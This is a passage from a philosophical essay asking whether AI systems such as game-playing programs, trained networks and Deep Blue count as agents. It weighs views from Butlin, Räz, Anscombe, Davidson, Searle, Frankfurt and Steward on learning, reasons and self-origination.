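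Butlin objects that AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions. It learns to output "panda" when it is in an internal state associated with images of pandas, yet it doesn't pursue any goal. AlexNet is trained by supervised learning, in which it is given the correct label after each answer and its answer doesn't affect which image comes next.

In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect its later inputs. It therefore has to learn which moves lead to rewarding situations, even if they earn nothing at the time. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in state *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

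*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the noughts-and-crosses network's estimate for its previous move was 0, the move brought no reward, and the network's next turn came in the position above, where its estimate for the middle right is 0.9. With *γ* = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, so the network raises its estimate for the earlier move. Over many games, these updates raise the estimates for the earlier moves that made a win possible.

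Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively because of a learning process that is sensitive to their instrumental value. That is, the process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must serve to increase reward over a whole episode, such as a game. By this definition, a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. A planning program whose programmer supplied its model of the world is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

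Butlin's verdicts on noughts and crosses are therefore the reverse of what the devaluation test suggests. He counts the trained network as an agent even though it keeps losing under the new goal, and excludes the search program, which adapts. His definition seems to explain why habits are actions, since a habit also comes from learning which acts bring rewards. It gives a less convincing reason to exclude the search program, which works out the consequences of each move before making it.

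In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Tim Räz (2016) argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its actions, and that it comes to own it by learning. This excludes systems that have not learned. His example is a simple model that defends against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the defender blocks the attack by moving the same way. At first the defender gives each reply a weight of 1, so it picks either with probability 1/2. Each success adds 1 to the weight of the reply that worked. After one success, ignoring the model's gradual forgetting, the defender repeats that reply to the same arrow with probability 2/3.

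Räz doesn't count the model's first moves as actions, because the designers and a random generator determine them. He accepts later moves as very rudimentary actions, because they come from probabilities that the model acquired through its own successes and failures. He compares this learner with a hard-wired model whose designers gave it the correct replies. After 250 rounds, the attacker starts pointing the wrong way. The success rate of one version of the learner falls from over 90% to under 10% and then recovers with further training, while the hard-wired model's rate falls from 100% to zero and stays there.

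The learner recovers only after repeated failures, whereas the devaluation test checks for immediate adjustment. Räz also considers a better hard-wired model that keeps a reply if it succeeds and switches if it fails. This model also adapts to the reversal, but he denies that it is even a candidate agent, because its designers anticipated every situation and specified how it would react.

The same objection seems to apply to the learner. Its designers chose its learning rule, which determines how it will respond to any series of successes and failures, apart from chance. Räz admits that the rule is theirs and suggests that more flexible models could take over more of the design. That makes ownership a matter of degree, and the better hard-wired model may have very little of it. Someone who thinks that links never add up to an action could also describe the learner as a larger set of links,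 each leading from a history of inputs to a reply.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

Zachary Kenton and co-authors define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Their definition mentions neither rewards nor a history of learning. According to *Discovering Agents*, a post summarising their paper, they formalise it using causal discovery. An investigator changes one variable, holds the others fixed and checks whether a second responds. If it does, she draws an arrow from the first to the second.

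She could apply the idea to noughts and crosses by changing where the cross lands when a program outputs "middle right" and checking whether the program's policy changes. The lookup table would keep producing the same outputs, while Räz's learner would gradually change its replies. Hershberger's chicks did badly on a test of this kind, since most of the time they kept running even after this had begun to drive the food away.

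Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition. A system must meet three conditions to have what they call functional agency. It must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and, when that relation changes, adapt in a way that maintains or improves its performance. They exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt. They also treat functional agency as a matter of degree. A robotic gripper that adjusts its policy when one of its fingers becomes less responsive has some functional agency, and a person who abandons a failed strategy for a different one has more.

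These definitions leave open how much outside help a system may have in adapting. The search program would adapt if an engineer updated its model of what its moves do, but the lookup table would also adapt if a programmer rewrote its entries. The search program computes its new moves from the updated model, whereas the programmer has to supply the table's new moves. That is a good reason to credit the search program with more of the adapting, but neither program would detect by itself that the effects of its moves had changed.

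### When training stops

Engineers often stop training a network once it plays well enough, then run it with fixed settings. If they froze the noughts-and-crosses network this way, it would keep losing the reversed game however often it played, just like the lookup table, and the two might produce the same move in all 2,423 positions. It is therefore unclear why the network should still be an agent if the table never was one.

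| Program | Plays the right move as soon as the goal is reversed | Adapts if its moves have different effects | Agent for Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No |
| Search program with built-in rules | Yes, if an engineer edits its goal | Only if an engineer edits its model | No |
| Network still in training | No | Yes, gradually | Yes |
| Frozen network | No | No | Yes |
| Program that learns a model and searches it | Yes, once it has experienced the new value | Yes, once it has experienced the new effects | Yes |

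Butlin prefers to say that agents are systems that perform actions, and that actions are outputs with the right kind of cause. On this view a frozen network can still act, since it still plays the middle right because such moves led to wins in training. One could instead say that agents are systems that can still learn in the right way, in which case freezing a network ends its agency. But we don't think that a person stops acting if she loses the ability to form new memories. The comparison is imperfect, because she can still work out what to do in a new situation, and the frozen network may not be able to.

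Butlin's answer has awkward implications. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to behave exactly like the first, but he counts only the first as an agent, because the second never learned from the effects of its own moves. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

Copying raises a further difficulty for Butlin, who says that his claims concern particular implementations, not algorithms. If engineers copy the frozen network's settings onto another computer, the new implementation has never played a training game. He could reply that the original training still explains what the copy does. But that training would also explain the moves in a lookup table that someone filled in by recording the network's answers, so he would have to say why copying the settings preserves agency and recording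 the answers doesn't.

Under Kenton and co-authors' definition, whether a game-playing network is an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The frozen network alone would not adapt if its moves had different effects, but the network together with its training process would, because training would then have produced a different policy. If the process that produced the policy counts as part of the system, even the lookup table might be an agent, because a competent programmer would have filled it in differently for a game with different rules.

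Another response is to ignore history and consider only what a system can do now. Butlin thinks such accounts have trouble separating AlexNet from a trained game-player, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. By that standard the search program has a better claim to agency than a frozen network that only rates moves. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends systems like the frozen network. Model-free learners look up an action according to their policy, but the paper points out that people also rely on quick, habitual thinking, and most of us agree that people can still have intentions when they do.

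In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing possible behaviours, assigning them expected values and learning from feedback. Freezing a network removes its capacity to learn from feedback but leaves it able to represent and rate its moves. Chai and Railton would probably regard this loss as serious, because they hold that continuing to adjust to feedback is part of what lets us say that a system solves problems itself.

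Miehling and colleagues point out that a language model adjusts its responses to the conversation so far while its internal parameters stay fixed. If a user told such a model that three in a row now loses, and it then chose the bottom right, it would have passed a version of the reversed-goal test without any change to its parameters. A researcher could check whether a given model can do this.

A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), distinguishes two forms of agency among reinforcement learners. They generally meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but those that search forward through a model of their environment can also do what Butlin thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. In these terms, the frozen network acts much as a rat with a habit does, while a program that has learned a model of the game and searches it can also act for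 reasons.

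## The view that action requires reasons the agent can grasp

Butlin holds that only the more sophisticated agents act for reasons. Many philosophers instead hold that acting for reasons is part of what it is to act. On their view, neither a gum-ball sorter that selects nor a search program that compares options acts unless it grasps a reason for what it selects.

The best argument for the view is that a person can make the same movement twice, with the same options each time, when only one of the movements is an action. If that is possible, having options can't be what makes the movement an action, and the person's reason is the obvious remaining difference.

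### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, "Why?" is a request for the person's reason for acting, which is different from a cause. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause but no reason for acting. A patient who says that his leg swung because the doctor tapped it also gives only a cause.

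A person can also reject the question, for instance by replying that she didn't know she was doing the thing. But answering "for no particular reason" does not reject it. Someone who doodles during a phone call may have no other answer, and she still doodles intentionally. Anscombe adds that if this were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no intentional action.

Her best-known example is a man working a pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* presents it as a series of "why" questions and answers. He is moving his arm up and down because he is operating the pump, he is operating the pump to get water into the house, and he is pumping the water to poison the people who live there. Each answer redescribes what he is doing in terms of a further aim. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on her book, notes that the answers reverse the order of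 the man's reasoning, which starts from the end he wants and works back to the means.

A chess player can answer in the same way. She moved her bishop to pin a knight, pinned the knight to stop it from defending a pawn, and wants to win the pawn. A search program's records may contain a similar chain, which an engineer could read afterwards. But Anscombe holds that people know what they are doing without observation. The player doesn't have to look at her hand, or at a record of her thoughts, to find out that she is attacking a pawn. The program doesn't check its records either, since the calculation simply produces the move. The dispute is over whether anything in the program counts as *knowing* why it moved.

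Even for people, the requirement that agents know what they are doing may be too strong. Davidson imagines a man who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies. The man has no idea whether he is succeeding, but Davidson holds that if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that he can usually check the copies and make more if he needs to, so he does know what he is in the middle of doing. If he has only one attempt, they doubt that he makes all ten intentionally. Davidson required only that a person know what she is doing under at least one description, such as "making carbon copies".

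### A reason must also cause the act

Suppose a programmer adds a column of reasons to the noughts-and-crosses table. The entry beside "middle right" is "because this completes a row", and the machine prints it whenever anyone asks why it made that move. The machine can now answer Anscombe's question in every position, but it would make the same moves if someone deleted the column.

Donald Davidson's theory explains what is wrong with these answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we explain an action by citing a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that this pair must also cause the action. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber, wanting a haircut and believing he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for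 the haircut. Davidson argued that this can only mean that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for cream soda didn't.

The table's printed reasons are like the cream soda, because they would make sense of the moves but don't produce them. In the search program, however, the score for a completed row and the calculation that playing in the middle right completes one together produce the move, much as Larry's desire and belief produce his trip. Anyone who denies that the program acts for a reason has to say that the score is not a desire or that the calculation is not a belief.

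Davidson also saw that a desire and belief can cause the movement they would justify without making it intentional. He describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally.

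The climber is aware of the same two options, holding on or letting go, whether he lets go deliberately or his grip loosens from nerves. So the number of options he has, or is aware of, can't explain why only the deliberate release is an action. The mere presence of a reason can't explain it either, since the nervous climber also has a reason to let go, and it causes his grip to loosen.

A chess program could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it calculates that giving up a rook will win the game, but the long calculation overheats a chip. The overheating makes the machine output the rook move before the program has selected any move. The calculation caused the move it supported, but only by accident.

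Philosophers have proposed several repairs to Davidson's theory. One is to require that the intention cause the movement directly, rather than by making the agent nervous. Another is to require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a man who meant to drop it would have opened his hand wider, but the nervous climber's grip would have slackened just the same. Harry Frankfurt doubted that any account of an action's prior causes could be adequate, and held that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening.

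A single chess move leaves a program little to guide once it has computed its output. Over a whole game, though, it recalculates after every reply, so its progress towards checkmate is sensitive to what its opponent does in a way that the climber's loosening grip is not. Sensitivity of this kind brings the program closer to acting for a reason, but it doesn't show that the program *grasps* one. (If Strawson is right that even the step from reasons to a decision is a "rational reflex", it is not obvious that people guide that step either.)

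### Did Deep Blue play chess?

The computer scientist David Gelernter wrote Time's *How Hard Is Chess* during Deep Blue's match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In a passage that Mind Matters (2019) quotes, he said that Deep Blue can win at chess, "but not because it wants to". In his view, it plays for the same reason a toaster toasts, because people designed it to.

The philosopher John Searle went further in a 1999 book review for The New York Review of Books, arguing that Deep Blue hadn't played chess at all. He said Kasparov was consciously studying the board and planning, and so was "quite literally, playing chess", while Deep Blue was manipulating symbols that its programmers used to stand for pieces and moves. It examined 200 million positions a second, gave each final position a score based on some 8,000 factors, by IBM's account, and selected the symbol for the move that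 led to the highest score. Searle wrote that the symbols could equally have stood for dance steps or for nothing, and the computer would have run the same way. If he is right that nothing in Deep Blue was about chess, it had no reasons to do with chess for the moves it selected.

Searle supports this with his Chess Room Argument. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, describe chess positions. He looks up each one in a rule book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins games without understanding chess. Searle concludes that no computer understands chess merely by running a program, since the man runs the same program and doesn't.

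If someone puts Anscombe's question to the man in Searle's room and asks why he attacked the queen, he can truthfully reply that he didn't know he was doing that. But he can explain that he passed back a particular symbol because the rule book required it. He acts for a reason, though not for a chess reason. The example is therefore better support for the claim that Deep Blue wasn't playing chess than for the claim that it did nothing. To show that it did nothing, Searle needs his further premise that the computer "does not know anything", which the man in the room doesn't illustrate.

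The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book Searle was reviewing, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only one part of a system. Kurzweil argued that he understands English though none of his neurons do, and that the whole room might likewise understand even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man doesn't understand because he can't get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole system can't either. Kurzweil is right that a whole may understand what its parts don't, but he still has to explain where the symbols' meaning comes from, and the system's size doesn't explain it.

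Drew McDermott had already answered a more general version of the complaint in 1997, when many commentators were saying that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" through millions of moves without understanding chess positions. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into smaller operations that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster's brain may compare the board with 10,000 positions she has studied, and the right one "just occurs" to her. We call this insight because she is unaware of the details. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it check the positions one by one, and the process would look blind. McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

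This is a good reply to anyone who objects to the search itself, but it only partly answers Searle. He could accept that thought consists of unthinking steps and still ask what makes those steps about chess. McDermott's most relevant remark is that chess masters can read a log of Deep Blue's calculations. He says IBM refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match because doing so would have been like bugging the hotel room where he discussed strategy. Searle would say that the logs mean something only to the people who read them. But the machine also uses its records of positions to compute its moves, and on Yetman's account such use is part of what makes a state represent something.

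McDermott conceded that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, since it couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. A chatbot that can discuss its moves is less narrow, but it wouldn't persuade Searle. He held that neural networks add nothing in principle, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation they can. He allowed, though, that an artificial brain might be conscious if it duplicated the causal powers of a biological one.

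In a later article, Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). He argued that a machine's malice could not be real without consciousness. Hibbard replies that a machine's behaviour can be dangerous whether or not the machine is conscious, which is true but doesn't show that the machine acts. Searle's case depends heavily on consciousness, so someone who thinks that a system could have goals without experiences can accept the Chess Room Argument and still reject his conclusion about agency.

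### When the reasons are equal

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, propose testing what an agent does when its reasons don't settle a choice. They take the test from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone deciding whether to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. After weighing everything, she finds the reasons equal. She could flip a coin or go over the reasons again. Chang thinks she could also *will* one of her considerations to be a reason. She might make her secret love of sequins her reason to join the circus, and by committing to it she would help make herself someone who cares about such things.

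According to Swanepoel and Corks, AI systems break ties in other ways. Their main example is a group of neural networks that vote on what a photograph shows. If the vote splits between "dog" and "cat", the system might choose whichever was more common in its training data, or compare how confident the networks were. If that fails, it might follow the network with the lowest index number or generate a random number. It never creates a reason, so Swanepoel and Corks conclude that it lacks a hallmark of agency.

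The photograph is a poor example, because the system is trying to find out what is true. A person who couldn't tell whether a picture showed a dog or a cat would be foolish to will a reason for its being a dog. A tie between two moves is a fairer test. In this position it is crosses' turn:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | X | O | X |
| Middle | O | X | O |
| Bottom | | | |

A cross in either bottom corner completes a diagonal and wins immediately. The bottom middle also wins, but one turn later. The left half of the board is a mirror image of the right, so any reason within the game for choosing one corner applies equally to the other, and further calculation can't break the tie. A search program that checks the squares from left to right and keeps the first of the best moves will always choose the bottom left. Another program might pick a corner at random.

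A person would probably just pick one too. She would say that she completed a row because she wanted to win, but if asked why she chose the left corner and not the right, she would say "for no particular reason", which Anscombe accepts as an answer. She has still acted, so acting doesn't require the power to create reasons. Swanepoel and Corks could agree about this case, since they accept that arbitrary picking is fine when little is at stake, such as when choosing between chicken and fish on a flight.

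Their argument therefore depends on important choices. They describe a manager who has two equally good candidates for a job and makes one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason to hire him. But if she already cared a little about debating, the candidates were not quite tied. If she didn't care about it at all, it is hard to see how her choice differs from an arbitrary pick with an explanation attached. Chang answers that the manager commits herself to that reason. That could be a real difference if, for example, she went on to value debating in later decisions.

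An engineer could imitate this by having the noughts-and-crosses program pick a corner at random and then add a small permanent bonus to its score for corners on that side. The program would then have a lasting preference that began with its own choice. Swanepoel and Corks would deny that it had willed a reason, because they think doing so requires a sense of self, which they say machines lack. But then the program is disqualified because it lacks a self, and the tie adds little to the argument. They also cite no experiments showing that people break ties in Chang's way. They suggest only that willed reasons "might just be" what saves us from paralysis, but flipping a coin would prevent paralysis equally well.

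### Choosing from a menu and taking a decision

Some of the disagreement may come from using "choose" and "decide" interchangeably. The computer scientist Bergstra (2012) separates them in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*. *Action determination* is settling what to do next, for instance by choosing from a menu of actions, as a driver does when a traffic light turns red and she has to brake gently, brake hard or drive on. *Decision taking* is more formal. Someone acting in a role, with explicit intentions and expectations, produces a piece of information that others may then put into effect. Signing a contract to buy a car is an example.

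Bergstra concludes that software agents "choose without deciding". A chess program selects moves from the available options, but it has no position of authority, and it needn't keep a record of what it intends or expects each move to achieve. He regards decision taking as an advanced feature that engineers could give to software, though he finds it hard to imagine an artificial agent with real authority unless it were impersonating a person.

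Bergstra's distinction between choosing and deciding is useful, but it doesn't set programs apart from people, because most human actions also happen without a decision in his sense. By his definition, which he admits is rather exotic, animals never take decisions, and neither do people when they act in real time. A grandmaster with ten seconds left on her clock chooses a move without deciding, yet she clearly acts.

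### Infants and animals

The main objection to requiring reasons is that infants and animals seem to act without being able to state any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire burning a log doesn't. It also describes a tradition, going back at least to Plato and Aristotle, that separates what animals can do from what people do intentionally. Philosophers in that tradition can say that reasons distinguish intentional human action from other kinds of action.

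A stricter defender might refuse to call anything else action. Onyeukaziri (2023), in *Action and Agency in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the philosopher Karol Wojtyła (later Pope John Paul II) as holding that only deliberate human acting counts as action. Onyeukaziri argues that an agent needs both intellect and will, and that AI systems cannot have free agency. A strict standard makes sense for his concern, which is moral responsibility, but less sense for telling actions from reflexes. A newborn's fingers close by reflex around anything that touches her palm, and some months later she reaches for a rattle. If the reach isn't an action because she can't give a reason for it, it falls into the same category as the newborn's grip.

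The defender could instead require only that the agent *have* a reason, whether or not she can state it. Onyeukaziri reports the philosopher Robert Audi's account, on which someone who drops a breakfast tray to wake Jan acts for a reason because he wants her awake and believes that dropping the tray will wake her. An infant who reaches for a rattle may well have a want and a belief connected in this way. Anscombe also discusses intention in animals, and treats "intentional" as a term for a way of describing events. We can describe a cat as crouching in order to catch a bird even though the cat can't tell us so.

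But this relaxed standard requires little grasp of reasons. Adams and Dickinson's rats seem to meet it, since their lever pressing depended on wanting the food. A program that searches a learned model of its game also seems to meet it, if Butlin is right that such a program acts for reasons. To exclude the program but not the rats, a defender of the view would have to show that only the rats have real wants, and requiring agents to grasp reasons doesn't settle that.

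Guidance, which Frankfurt used to explain what the climber lacked, doesn't require stated reasons either. A cat adjusts its path as the bird hops away, and Tyler Burge ascribes action even to much simpler organisms. If these are actions, the ability to grasp and give reasons is needed only for one important kind of action, and a system without it may still act in another way. So we can't tell from a chess program's inability to say why it moved whether it is more like the cat or the fire.

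## The view that action must originate in the organism or agent itself

A cat can't say why it is stalking a bird, but the stalking still seems to come from the cat. Several philosophers think a movement is an action when it comes from the agent as a whole, rather than from some part of it or from something outside. Most of them care little about how many other movements were available, but one influential version of the view requires that the agent could have moved differently given the same past and laws of nature.

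### Frankfurt's spider

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt argued that an agent must guide a movement while it is happening for it to count as action, and that this is true even of spiders. A spider is acting when it walks, but not when someone moves its legs in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. Frankfurt thought the same contrast separates what people do from what merely happens to their bodies. He concluded that an account of action can't rely on higher faculties that spiders lack, which rules out the ability to grasp reasons as a general requirement.

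In his account, behaviour is purposive if it adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and if whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustment. A walker who leans into a gust meets this condition, because the wind explains the push and her sense of balance explains the lean. A leaf doesn't meet it when swirling wind blows it off course and back again, because the wind explains both movements.

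Purposive behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which helps her to see, but she doesn't guide the widening. The knee jerk isn't an action either. Its pathway helps to keep a standing person steady, so the reflex may serve a purpose, but she doesn't guide it.

Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. If he is happy with its speed and direction, he may do nothing, yet he is guiding the car because he is ready to step in if it drifts. He could be ready in this way even in a deterministic world. A search program recalculates after every reply, so its play is purposive in roughly Frankfurt's sense. It is harder to say whether the program guides its play. We can contrast a person with the mechanism inside her that controls her pupils, but with the program we would first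 have to know that there is an agent to do the guiding, which is Wong's problem of agenthood.

Later philosophers have extended the theory to automatic and habitual actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds their versions problematic and recommends another of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere movements are inherently different. If that claim is right, a program's outputs would not be actions just because the program can make adjustments.

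### The whole animal and its parts

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) argues that even simple organisms act when their coordinated behaviour comes from the whole individual and not just from a subsystem. By this criterion, a single-celled creature that beats its many hairs in step to swim away from acid could be acting, although it has no brain. The knee jerk doesn't qualify, because a few nerve fibres, the spinal cord and one muscle are enough to produce it. By contrast, when a person kicks a ball, her eyes, her sense of balance and both her legs contribute.

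But the criterion can't depend on how much of the body takes part. A sneeze is a reflex even though it involves the face, throat and chest, and a person can deliberately move just one finger. A defender of the criterion could say that a subsystem in the brainstem produces the sneeze and merely recruits the rest of the body. But particular circuits in the brain also produce a deliberate kick. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* addresses the general problem of how movements caused by an agent's mental states can count as movements that the whole agent performs. It looks for the answer in the norms that apply to creatures able to move themselves.

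Among programs, the criterion favours search over look-up. The noughts-and-crosses table uses only one row for each move, whereas the search program can't move unless the parts that generate moves, follow them up and compare the results all work together. But this coordination doesn't show that there is an individual in which the behaviour originates.

### Settling what happens

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, holds that agency requires more than guidance or coordination. An agent must *settle* what will happen to her body at the time she acts, which she can do only if nothing has settled it already. Agency is therefore a two-way power, the power to do something or not to do it. If the past and the laws of nature necessitate a movement, the agent has nothing to settle. On this view, which Steward calls Agency Incompatibilism, agency itself, and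 not just free will or responsibility, is incompatible with determinism.

Clarke explains in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that, on this view, dancing, making a decision and absent-mindedly scratching one's head are all exercises of agency, as are the activities of cows and spiders. The view holds that each must unfold indeterministically from start to finish.

Steward (2014), *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, motivates this view with the example of a brick that breaks a window. The brick causes the damage, but only because someone threw it, so we trace the cause back past the brick. With agents, Steward thinks, earlier causes influence what happens without determining it, and the agent has to turn that influence into movement. If something else wholly caused the agent to move, that other thing would be the real source of the movement.

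Steward requires only that the individual action was not inevitable in every detail. She doesn't claim that someone who chooses a job for good reasons could have chosen a different one given the same reasons. A bored cat may be unable to resist stalking a mouse, but it can go round an obstacle one way or the other and pounce a little sooner or later. Steward says she might be incapable of staying outside a burning house with her children in it, but she could go in by the front door or the back. She would presumably say that the father who goes into the pond after his daughter couldn't have stayed on the bank but could have entered the water differently.

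She uses the same idea against Frankfurt's argument that people can be responsible for what they couldn't have avoided. In her version of his example, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, who also wants Ridley dead, puts a device in Gunnar's brain that will make him shoot if he wavers. Gunnar never wavers, and Cosser does nothing. Gunnar seems responsible even though he was bound to shoot Ridley. Steward replies that if the device had taken over, the shooting would not have been Gunnar's action, so he did have the alternative of not performing that action. Ezio Di Nucci similarly argues that Frankfurt's earlier example fails if acting means guiding one's movements, as Frankfurt himself held in 1978.

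A search program with no source of chance clearly doesn't meet Steward's condition, because its move and the timing of every operation leading to it are inevitable. The number of moves the rules permit makes no difference. List, by contrast, requires only alternatives that are compatible with a description of the system as an agent. Steward also has a separate reason to exclude computers. She thinks only animals have bodies in the sense that agency requires, and she doubts that the idea of any other kind of agent is coherent.

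### Is anything really unsettled?

Steward draws partly on evidence from psychology. Infants as young as three months treat some of what they see as things that move themselves. Shaun Nichols's experiments on everyday beliefs suggest that people think agents can do a thing or not, while objects must do whatever their circumstances determine. Steward argues that this way of thinking probably evolved because it is useful, and that it is probably useful because animals really work differently from inanimate things.

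The evidence gives more support to her description of how people think than to the idea that actions are undetermined. A mouse benefits from treating a cat as a creature that wants to catch it and might come from either side, and it benefits just as much if the cat's route is determined but the mouse can't predict it.

Steward accepts that physicists might one day show that determinism is true, although she denies that the question belongs to physics alone. If their case were incontrovertible, she says, she would have to withdraw her claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. She would apparently give up her theory before she gave up the belief that people and cats act. That is sensible, but it weakens the case against counting programs as agents. If we could learn that a cat's every movement was inevitable and still regard the cat as an agent, then a chess program's determinism isn't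 enough to show that the program is not an agent.

Another difficulty concerns the details of an action that Steward takes to be undetermined. As Wu points out, someone reaching for a glass doesn't decide on the exact path of her hand. If she has no say over the path, it is hard to see how its being undetermined could make the reach hers. Steward discusses a related complaint, that it doesn't matter to a rescuer's responsibility whether she used the door or the window. Steward agrees, but replies that without such open details there would be no agent to hold responsible.

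### Adding a random number generator

An engineer can easily give a program more than one causally open move. In the noughts-and-crosses position where a cross in either bottom corner wins at once, the search program rates the corners equally. Suppose the engineer connects the program to a Geiger counter, which clicks when it detects radiation, and places the counter beside a weakly radioactive sample. The program takes the left corner if the counter clicks within the next second, and the right corner if it doesn't. If radioactive decay is truly random, nothing in the past settles which corner the program will take.

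This wouldn't satisfy Steward, who thinks agency is threatened both when the past determines the future and when the parts of a whole determine the whole. Random events among the parts don't remove the second threat. The counter clicks, a circuit registers the click, and the output follows. If the engineer moved the counter to another building and had an assistant phone in the result, the program would choose each corner as often as before, but it would be obvious that the program doesn't settle which corner is chosen. It doesn't settle this when the counter is inside the case either.

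But the same worry arises for animals. If an undetermined event in a cat's brain makes it pounce now rather than a moment later, the timing looks like luck, and the cat seems to control it no more than the program controls the click. Steward therefore needs what she calls top-down causation, in which the whole animal affects its parts in a way that doesn't reduce to some parts affecting others.

Her argument for it concerns coincidence. To type a paragraph, Steward needs her knowledge of English, her thoughts about what to say, her balance and the positions of eight fingers to work together at the right moments. Explaining each of these by an earlier state of her neurons would only explain one enormous coincidence by another. In a case she takes from Aristotle, a man goes to a well for a drink and meets ruffians who kill him. His arrival and theirs each have a cause, but nothing explains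 why they arrived at the same time. When she types, by contrast, something must explain why everything happens together. Steward thinks it is a higher-level system that coordinates the others, and that the animal is the highest such system.

Computers also coordinate their parts, which is a problem for Steward's argument. Before a chess program can compare two moves, the memory has to deliver each position and the processor has to score it, in the right order. This coordination is no coincidence, because a control system keeps the operations in step. Yet Steward says that when a computer opens a program, events among its parts fully explain what happens. She could reply that engineers arranged the computer's coordination, but evolution arranged the cat's. She describes her account of top-down causation as far from final.

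*Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) agrees with Steward that causation doesn't run only from parts to wholes, but argues that agents could still settle things in a deterministic world. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, is closer to Steward's view. He argues that more than one action can be physically open to an agent who still controls the choice enough for it to be more than luck. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply to a paper by Potter and Kevin Mitchell, objects that an open future wouldn't make anyone more responsible. It points out that, on Potter and Mitchell's own account, organisms have to constrain small-scale randomness before control can emerge. If that is right, randomness is mostly something an agent has to manage, and adding more of it to a chess program wouldn't bring the program closer to acting.

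### Norms that come from staying alive

A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from poison. The nutrients are good for it because they keep it alive, and no designer had to decide this. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) base their definition of agency on cases like this. They require a system to maintain itself and to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings by norms that arise from its own survival. *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (Djedovic 2020) similarly defines natural agency as the capacity to act in accordance with one's own norms. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea 2024) describes a common view that organisms' integration gives them a special causal power over themselves, letting them take the initiative and move on their own.

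A chess program has no stake of this kind in winning. It could lose a thousand games and be in the same condition afterwards. Even if an engineer decided to delete it after ten defeats, its survival would depend on her rule, and the program would go on playing as before. She would get closer to the bacterium by breeding programs. If she kept the winners, copied them with small changes and repeated this many times, the survivors would play well because worse players had disappeared, which is roughly how bacteria came to swim towards nutrients. But the programs still wouldn't maintain themselves. A bacterium constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, whereas someone can switch a program off for a year and restart it.

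Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare current AI systems with a bacterium to argue that the systems lack even basic agency. The bacterium continually adapts to its surroundings, they say, while AI systems operate within the rigid boundaries of objectives that people programmed and lack the adaptability that agency requires. The claim about adaptability is too sweeping, since Räz's simple learner changes its replies when they stop working. Their point about objectives is stronger, because the learner can't change what counts as a success.

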